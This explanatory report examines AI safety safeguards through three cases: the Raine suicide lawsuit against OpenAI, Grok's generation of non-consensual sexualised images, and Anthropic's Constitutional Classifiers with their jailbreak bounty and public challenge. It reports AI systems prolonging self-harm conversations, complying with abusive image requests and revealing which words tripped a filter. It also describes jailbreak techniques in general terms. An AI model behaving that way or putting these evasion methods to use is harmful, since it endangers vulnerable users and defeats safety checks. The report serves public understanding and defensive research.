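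The law firm Edelson PC filed its *First Amended Complaint* for the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. The complaint cites the system card for GPT-5, the safety report OpenAI published with that model. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers used single prompts and 73.5% when they used conversations of several turns. The two tests may have differed in difficulty as well as length, so length may not explain the whole drop, but a perfect score on the first test clearly gave little information about the second.

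### The Raine case: flags without intervention

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, the day the company published its statement about long conversations. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system analysed every message and image in their son's chats and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with scores above 50% and 23 above 90%. By their account, flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. They allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age. They also allege that the last image he uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm, although the image and the months of messages before it pointed to immediate danger.

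If the allegations are right, they describe two different failures. The score of 0% would be a detection failure of the kind OpenAI acknowledged in August, when it wrote that its classifier sometimes underestimates severity. The 377 flags would show a failure to act. A guardrail needs both a detector and an action, so a better classifier doesn't help users if the product responds to high and low scores the same way.

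The detector also has to assess a user's messages together. One message with a score of 50% is weak evidence, since the writer may be quoting a song or asking about a friend. Hundreds of flags on one teenager's account over a few months are much stronger evidence, but a system that scores each message separately will miss the pattern. Edelson PC claims that OpenAI could already analyse whole conversations and chose not to use this ability to intervene.

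The lawyers also compare ChatGPT's handling of self-harm with its handling of copyright. ChatGPT refused to reproduce the text of a book and refused Raine's request for an image of a public figure, so OpenAI evidently knew how to make it respond firmly to requests it detected. OpenAI also responded more strongly to threats against other people. It said that a small team reviews such conversations, can ban accounts, and may inform the police if the threat is imminent. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

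In October 2025, the family amended its complaint to add the claim that OpenAI had relaxed its self-harm safeguards in the months before the death, *Time* reported (Ostrovsky, 2025). The family alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to let users feel "heard and understood" and never to quit the conversation. It says that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. OpenAI gives a somewhat different history, dating the training in supportive language to early 2023.

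OpenAI replied in court in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

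The 100 referrals and the 377 flags could both be accurate, because a product can repeatedly recommend a hotline while continuing the conversation that makes the recommendation necessary. The number of referrals shows that the model often recognised the subject, but not that a referral was still a sensible response after the first few had failed. Neither count can establish whether a stronger response would have saved Raine.

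### New measures and OpenAI's figures

The family asked for mandatory age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI has since adopted versions of the age checks and parental controls.

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported in September that OpenAI was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, which work through a problem before answering. Unlike the usual fallback, this sends the user to a model that OpenAI says applies safety guidelines more consistently.

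Parental controls let parents link their account to a teenager's and receive alerts about signs of serious distress. Age prediction estimates whether a user is under 18, so that protections for minors do not depend entirely on the age a user gives. The estimate can be wrong, restricting an adult or leaving a minor without those protections.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors also helped OpenAI with its testing by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports results for an updated GPT-5. An answer counts as compliant if it fits the company's written guides to good and bad behaviour.

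| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in non-compliant answers in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Compliant answers in automated tests, before and after | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Fall in undesired answers as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

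The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs. The percentages are small, but NPR (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

Software graded the automated tests, which used more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. OpenAI chose cases likely to produce bad answers, so the 9% failure rate on suicide and self-harm does not apply to ordinary use. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found a smaller improvement. On psychosis and mania, non-compliant answers fell from 73% to 8% in the automated tests, a reduction of about 89%, whereas the clinicians found 39% fewer undesired answers. The clinicians found the smaller improvement even though they compared the update with GPT-4o,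 which OpenAI had already described as worse in mental-health emergencies than the first GPT-5. The two sets of conversations may differ, but the gap is a good reason to give the clinicians' figures more weight.

Clinicians agreed with each other on 71–77% of the answers they rated, compared with the 50% expected if two people labelled an evenly divided set at random. Clinicians therefore disagree fairly often about what a good answer is, so a score of 92% mainly measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's guides.

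OpenAI also built a test from long conversations it expected to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. It added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to the standard tests for future models, bringing into the release process some research it had left out in April.

### What changed in 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. In May, OpenAI introduced two measures to address dangers that emerge over time.

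One safeguard carries information between chats. A person might reveal suicidal thoughts in one conversation and ask an apparently harmless question in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

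In tests spanning several conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe answers in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. For long single conversations, OpenAI reported a 50% improvement from its May updates. It gave no starting rates, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors, and a mistake about someone's mental health could affect later chats. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries.

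The other measure, Trusted Contact, lets an adult name one person for OpenAI to notify. According to OpenAI's Japanese announcement, *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), trained reviewers assess cases flagged by automated detection before any notice goes out. Notifying a contact is a much stronger response than showing a hotline number, but it is available only for people who have already signed up.

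In September an NPR reporter tried to find out how users would learn of Trusted Contact. She, her editor and several other users had never received a prompt about it. A colleague who opened a new account didn't get one either, and when she asked about the feature by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of another app. Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations. OpenAI reported "good adoption" without giving numbers.

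In August OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for minors. It automatically includes anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings. Child-safety experts told the news site Engadget that OpenAI first had to prove it could be trusted with such a product (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*).

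The advocacy group Common Sense Media then tested the teen version. In October it reported failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk, according to Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026). OpenAI's figures compare its models with its own earlier ones, so they can show large gains even when an outside tester finds the result unacceptable for children.

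### The lawsuits

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or gave people information about harming themselves. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in The San Francisco Focal, a local news site.

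Mathias Habib, 15, died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental alerts. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody notified them, according to the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI (*Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). The alerts work only if a parent has linked their account to the child's, so they do not guarantee that a family will be warned.

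*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a different kind of claim, brought by eight state attorneys general on 14 October and by Florida in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also allege that users can easily get around some of the guardrails. In such cases, a company's published test scores could become evidence of what it led the public to believe.

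The courts have not settled whether OpenAI is liable for deaths that families blame on ChatGPT. In April, a federal judge allowed a suit over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, to continue alongside a state case over his mother's death. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the ruling concerned the overlap between the two cases, not who was responsible. Around the start of December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described OpenAI's liability as unresolved.

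### How much to intervene

OpenAI's privacy objection has some merit. People tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and some may stop if they expect a stranger to read the conversation or call the police. Notifying a parent could also put a teenager at risk if the parent is contributing to the distress.

False positives add to this, because so few users are in crisis. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 1,500 in a million. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of everyone else would raise 1,350 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones. If each alert went straight to a relative, almost four in five of the families contacted would receive a false alarm about suicide.

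That is a strong argument against notifying anyone based on one score, but it is much weaker against milder actions, because a person flagged by mistake loses little if ChatGPT switches to a more careful model or withholds details of a method. The argument also weakens as flags accumulate. The Raine family alleges hundreds of flags over several months, and a human reviewer could have looked at that one account without OpenAI having to review everyone who mentioned suicide once.

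Ending the conversation, as the family wants, is harder to judge. It would stop the harmful answers, but it could also cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to at that moment. Continuing to talk while refusing any information about methods seems better in principle, but it relies on the model behaving consistently over a long conversation, and OpenAI has admitted weakness there. A separate output check that does not depend on the main model's training would help.

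Trusted Contact asks for consent in advance, which deals with much of the privacy problem. Members of peer-support groups for people with suicidal thoughts had asked for something similar, the psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR. But Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and she doubted that a chatbot could persuade them to reach out. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University thought that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. That improvement would not require a better detector. Lockman also wants research on the feature's effects before she believes that it saves lives. OpenAI's published tests cannot show whether it does, because they grade ChatGPT's answers and do not follow what happens to the people who receive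 them.

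## Grok's image editing and the restrictions added after release

On 29 December 2025, the social network X began letting users edit photographs by describing the change they wanted. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, made the edits and posted the results publicly. People used the feature to alter photographs of strangers and celebrities so that they appeared in underwear or swimwear and in provocative poses, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. Some of the photographs showed children.

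The trend took off on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Peryton Intelligence, a firm that studies online hate, counted 199,612 requests at the peak on 2 January. Grok carried out plain requests, so users did not need a jailbreak. xAI's rules prohibited sexualised images of minors, but no check reliably enforced them.

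### What is known about testing before release

Little is public about how xAI tested the feature, and most of the evidence concerns staffing and written policy. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports of internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. The state of Virginia, which sued in November 2026, gives the same figure for the period before Grok's image and video tool launched. It also says that X laid off about half of its trust-and-safety engineers in November 2025, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026).

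Virginia also cites Grok's published system prompt, which included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a minor (AP's *Virginia files 'spicy mode’ lawsuit against Elon Musk’s businesses* quotes the passage). Such an instruction can reduce needless refusals in a text chatbot, but when applied to a photograph of a real person, it resolves doubts about age and consent in the requester's favour.

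The EU's Digital Services Act requires X, as a very large platform, to assess and reduce such risks from its services. X has published three annual reports under the act. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of them, and that in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

None of these accounts mentions a red-team exercise on the editing feature, so it is unclear whether xAI missed the problem or knew about it and released the feature anyway. Virginia alleges that the choice was deliberate and that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen Grok's content limits while xAI trailed its rivals. Either way, a tester could have found the fault in minutes by uploading a colleague's photograph and asking for the obvious edit.

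### How many images Grok made

The two main estimates of how many sexualized images Grok produced come from The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. The Times article, included in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), describes both methods. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the totals.

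| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| Classification | Two AI models, with a manual check of some results | AI-assisted |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Estimate | At least 1.8 million in nine days | About 3 million in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children |

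The totals differ partly because CCDH counted more kinds of people over a longer period. heise online's *Analyses* also calls the newspaper's figure a conservative reading of its data.

Sampling error adds little uncertainty to CCDH's total. The group classed 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised, or 65%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. Applied to the 4.6 million images Grok posted, that gives between 2.97 and 3.03 million sexualised images. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on only 101 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

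Classification errors could matter more. If the method wrongly marked one in a thousand of the other images as a sexualised picture of a child, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. Vergnolle writes that Grok made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is firmer than such an estimate allows. CCDH also did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. But both estimates cover only images that Grok posted on X, so they leave out anything people made privately in the separate Grok app.

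Even with these doubts, false alarms were a poor reason to release the feature without a strong filter. Sexualised images were so common that if a filter had caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of other images, over 99% of its flags would have been correct. If a filter with the same error rates had looked only for sexualised images of children, about half of its flags would have been correct.

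### Restrictions that covered part of the product

X's Safety account first responded by warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. The companies then changed the product in stages. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) covers the first change. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* (2026) describes the changes of 14 January, and CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* covers the changes reported in October.

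| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers can generate or edit images through Grok on X | Subscribers' requests, and the separate Grok app, which stayed free |
| 14 January | Grok's account on X refuses to edit real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers | Other ways of reaching Grok |
| 14 January | Blocks by location where such images are illegal | Users in other places |
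| By 14 October | UK users of the standalone Grok service cannot view, generate or share pornographic content | Users in other countries |

Requiring payment can reduce the number of requests, and it may deter people who do not want their name on a bill. But it adds no check on the photograph, the request or the result, so a subscriber could make the same image as before. Virginia alleges that the payment requirement made the abuse profitable and that X's revenue from mobile in-app purchases rose 18% in one day.

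The ban on revealing edits restricted content, but it applied only to Grok's public account on X. People could also use Grok through a private chat, a standalone app and a website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, published after 14 January, said the standalone app reportedly still undressed real people. A check on every image leaving the shared image generator would have covered all these routes.

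The location blocks covered the UK, but The Verge found that free accounts there could still undress pictures of real women through X's apps and websites, according to TechSpot (2026). On 14 January, Musk asked X users whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation. This invited users to red-team a live product without the controls a professional exercise would have, and a successful attack could produce another sexualised image of someone who had not agreed to take part.

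### Reuters' repeat tests

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok after X announced the new limits. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) found that the chatbot still made sexualised images when users said the subject did not consent. The reporters submitted photographs of clothed people with 98 prompts in two rounds, and Grok complied with most of them, according to TechStory. In the first round, it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had described the subject as particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the image would be used to degrade the person.

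These results show that Grok failed to act on information that should have led it to refuse, but they do not give a failure rate for ordinary use because the reporters chose difficult cases. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok's public account had stopped producing the earlier flood of images, which is consistent with a restriction on one route. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, Reuters also tried similar requests on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. A stronger safeguard was therefore possible with existing technology.

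Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that in June WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and a US politician still available on Grok.com. A block on new edits does not remove old ones. In November Virginia's investigators found that Grok still sexualised ordinary photographs without asking about consent. When a filter blocked a request, Grok identified the words that had triggered it and suggested alternatives, which an attacker normally has to work out by trial and error.

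xAI answered Reuters' questions with the words "Legacy Media Lies". Its reply to the state lawsuits was fuller. The company called sexual content involving minors abhorrent and said that it had tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. X said it would keep adjusting the protections as abusers changed tactics, according to Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*, and the company has sued one user for making such images. Some users did look for ways around the filters after January. The explanation does not fit the first days, when a plain request was enough.

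### Investigations and lawsuits

In January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the investigation also covers whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before deployment, so it may reveal more about the testing. Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided on 3 December. She considers it a test of whether the EU will enforce the law while the US administration presses the EU to scale back.

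The UK regulator Ofcom also began investigating X in January and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The investigation covers X's risk assessment, reporting tools and decisions on reported content, so it mostly concerns how images spread after Grok makes them. In October Ofcom said it had gathered extensive evidence and would determine whether X had complied with its duties. If it finds grounds to think X has not, it must issue a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision.

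California's attorney general has opened a separate investigation, which Engadget mentioned in November without reporting a result. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer-protection laws. Virginia argues that the companies misled users by promising "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity. The state can compare that promise with what the product did, so it doesn't have to show that the law required a particular safeguard.

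### What the EU ban requires

An EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council and the Parliament each added a version in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. TNW's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* links the lawmakers' demands to the Grok images.

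Under the official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), being able to produce the material is not enough to make a system illegal. A provider may not put a system on the market in two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material.
- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and correct reported misuse.

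Whether the ban applies to a general image editor such as Grok therefore depends mainly on the provider's safeguards. The law's introductory text lists examples including refusal training, runtime guardrails, output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Under that text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A regulator could use tests like Reuters' to show that an outcome is reproducible, and refusals by competing products to show what state-of-the-art safeguards can do. A separate provision bans using a system to make the material.

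According to the introductory text, the ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check a system's compliance, but only if national law provides a defence. Testers in a country without one could still be at legal risk.

The ban on imagery of adults covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. It excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. Many of the edits in the January scandal that put women in swimwear would probably fall outside it, although other laws may apply. Material involving children is defined separately.

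Breaching the EU ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework to enforce the ban.

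### The free-expression objection

Filters for sexual images also block lawful expression, including satire, art and pictures their subjects want. xAI marketed Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy" questions that other AI systems reject, and some adults want such a product. EU lawmakers accept that their ban interferes with free expression but consider it justified and narrow. The ban does not cover cartoonish images, art that does not realistically depict identifiable people, or edits made with the person's explicit consent.

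A filter cannot apply the consent exception because a photograph does not show whether the person in it agreed to the edit. The provider has to either collect proof of consent or refuse more edits than the law prohibits. X chose the second option on 14 January when it banned revealing edits of real people, a rule that would cover Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. This restricts people editing their own photographs, but that loss seems small compared with the harm to people who never consented, especially as the rule still allows sexual images of invented adults.

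## How Anthropic built and tested its Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop people who spend days trying to get weapons instructions from a model that already refuses to give them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which was meant to stop universal jailbreaks in one field: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

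The researchers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because they have in mind a non-expert attacker who needs help with nearly every step of a long process and cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A single leaked answer would not help such a person much.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With an unrestricted model, each step works 95% of the time, so the whole process works about 8% of the time (0.95^50). With the classifiers in place, they assume that the attacker gets full answers to 60% of the questions and half the detail for the rest, and that a step with half the detail works 50% of the time. The average success rate per step then falls to 77%, and the chance of completing the process to about two in a million. They admit that this model is crude, since a real person could ask again or repeat a failed step, but it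 explains why they were willing to tolerate some leaks.

### From a written list to a working filter

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden side includes acquiring or producing restricted chemicals, and the permitted side includes explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines. The researchers turn the list into training data in three steps:

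1. A language model without safety training writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Software rewrites the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and putting them into the form of known jailbreaks.
3. The researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless text and fine-tune two language models on the result, one to check inputs and one to check outputs.

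GovTech trained its off-topic guardrail in a similar way. If a new threat appears, the researchers can edit the list and generate new data.

The input classifier checks the user's message before Claude answers. It also flags any attempt to agree on a code with the model, whatever the subject, because the output classifier might not be able to interpret an encoded answer.

The output classifier has a harder job because it must judge an answer before it is complete. Claude displays its answer while writing it, and holding the answer back until it could be checked in full would make the user wait. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold.

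Since the system cannot take back a decision to stop, the highest score so far matters more than the current one. Training only on the highest score can be unstable, however, because the classifier then learns from a single token in each answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore change the score during training:

training score = (1 − *ω*) × current score + *ω* × highest score so far

The weight *ω* rises gradually from 0 to 1, so training begins with the stable method and ends with the one that matches actual use.

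A filter of this kind could still stop an answer too late. To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 10,000 attacks and, for each answer the output classifier blocked, kept only the text the user would have received before the block. That text was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attacks.

### Why the filter needs harmless examples

A classifier trained only on weapons questions and general conversation could learn to treat all technical chemistry as dangerous. It would then give high scores to chemistry students' questions, and a threshold high enough to allow those questions would miss more attacks. Training on harmless examples close to the forbidden subject therefore helps reduce both false alarms and missed attacks.

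Sharma and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on the general pool of harmless text but without the examples generated from the permitted list. Including those examples improved the detection of attacks by over 40%. The permitted list also contains harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing, which the classifier is supposed to leave to Claude's safety training. When a version blocks too many questions of one kind, the researchers can add that kind to the permitted list and retrain.

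### The bug bounty on the prototype

Anthropic ran a two-month bug bounty through HackerOne, a platform where organisations pay outsiders for the faults they report. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active. Participants knew how the system was designed and tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. A successful report could earn up to $15,000.

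The researchers compiled the main points from an unrestricted model's answers to each question, and an LLM judge counted how many of those points a participant had obtained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unrestricted model's average, and a universal jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed.

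None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report passed on more than five. They estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate combines usage logs with the hours participants said they spent, which may be too high.

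The best reports mostly exploited the judge. Participants rephrased a weapons question as a general one, or got the model to write very long answers that happened to mention many of the expected points. The researchers read some of these answers and thought the judge had greatly overrated their usefulness. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed that error.

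The researchers also ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. With safety training alone, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, so Anthropic could not have released it. The bounty showed that a very strict filter could withstand these participants' attacks, but not whether a filter practical enough to release could do the same.

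### The automated test of the revised version

For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of harmless subjects, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They also limited the subject to chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that shares the paper's title, reports that 86% of 10,000 computer-generated attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

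The classifiers had far smaller drawbacks than the prototype. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude.

The attacks combined known techniques with changes such as translation and ciphers. Sharma and colleagues kept only those that worked on an unrestricted model. They also held out 5,681 attacks for testing that used methods absent from the training data, a better test than familiar attacks. But all the attacks came from a fixed collection, and none adapted to the classifiers. The researchers chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives, so results on new attacks could be somewhat worse.

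At a success rate of 4.4% per attack, a persistent person could still get some answers. If 50 attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 90%. A universal jailbreak is much harder, and no single way of altering the prompts got answers to all ten questions.

### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude protected by classifiers that targeted chemical weapons content. The challenge had eight levels, each with one forbidden question. Participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on them.

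Nobody cleared every level in the first five days, but four participants did over the last two. Anthropic judged one of their techniques to be a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline, partly because the participant had to supply parts of the final answer. The other two participants got detailed answers to all the questions, but their techniques did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

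Anthropic announced that 339 people participated. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) specifies that this figure includes only people who got past the first question. The four who finished took 50 hours on average, and each took at least 33.

The challenge produced a universal jailbreak and the bounty did not, although the estimated effort was lower in the challenge. On seven of the eight questions, the challenge also had a higher pass mark than the bounty, which had required half the unrestricted model's average score.

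Feedback probably made a large difference. In the challenge, an automated grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, and they could keep trying. Participants who passed the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of feedback on it. Bounty participants could usually resubmit a report only once. A real attacker has no such grader and would have to test the instructions in practice, which is slow and dangerous. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the challenge, whereas in normal operation it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them.

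The filter had also changed. The prototype blocked 44% of ordinary traffic, which left attackers few harmless-looking messages to work with, and the version in the challenge was probably more permissive. Since the feedback and the filter both changed, comparing the two tests does not show how much each contributed to the difference in results.

Anthropic points out that even successful jailbreaks tended to produce poorer answers, which scored below the unrestricted model's average on seven of the eight questions. But participants moved on as soon as they passed a question, so these scores do not show how much more they could have obtained.

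### From the tests to a released product

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic launched with this level of protection, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic acknowledged that the model's classifiers might be easier to beat than the ones people had attacked in February, because they were smaller and designed to produce fewer false positives.

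Anthropic added other safeguards around the Constitutional Classifiers. Slower, more powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards, when delay does not matter. Outside firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. A permanent bounty pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, so red teaming continues after release. Anthropic says it can often fix a weakness within 1 to 10 days by adjusting the classifiers, but that a more fundamental flaw could take months.

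### Checking the answer together with the question

Anthropic soon had to make a more fundamental change. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past the first generation. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless-looking material and has the model reassemble them. In the other, the model answers in a disguised form that looks harmless unless it is read alongside the question.

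These disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, but it scored 32% and 49% under two such attacks. The researchers worry about the difference between those two scores because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", which scores each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This makes code words easier to recognise, since the classifier also has the message that introduced them. But it required a larger model to check the output, and raised the cost of the classifiers by 50%.

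### How a cascade reduces the cost

A cascade uses a cheap classifier on all traffic and sends only suspicious cases to an expensive one. Suppose the second stage costs ten times as much as the first and handles 5% of the traffic. If the first stage costs 1 unit per conversation, the average total is:

1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 units

That is 1.5 times the compute of the first stage alone, compared with 10 units for running the second-stage classifier on everything. Many false positives are acceptable in the first stage because a flag leads to another check, not a refusal. Harmful conversations it misses are more serious because the second stage never receives them.

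In Anthropic's first cascade, the first classifier needed about a third as much compute as the second to process the same traffic, and it passed on about 10% of what it saw. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade took about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first classifier used more than three-quarters of that, so further savings had to come from there.

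### Activation probes

When Claude processes text, it produces large sets of intermediate numbers, called activations, which normally serve only to generate the next token. An activation probe uses them a second time. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

probability = *σ*(*w* · *a* + *b*)

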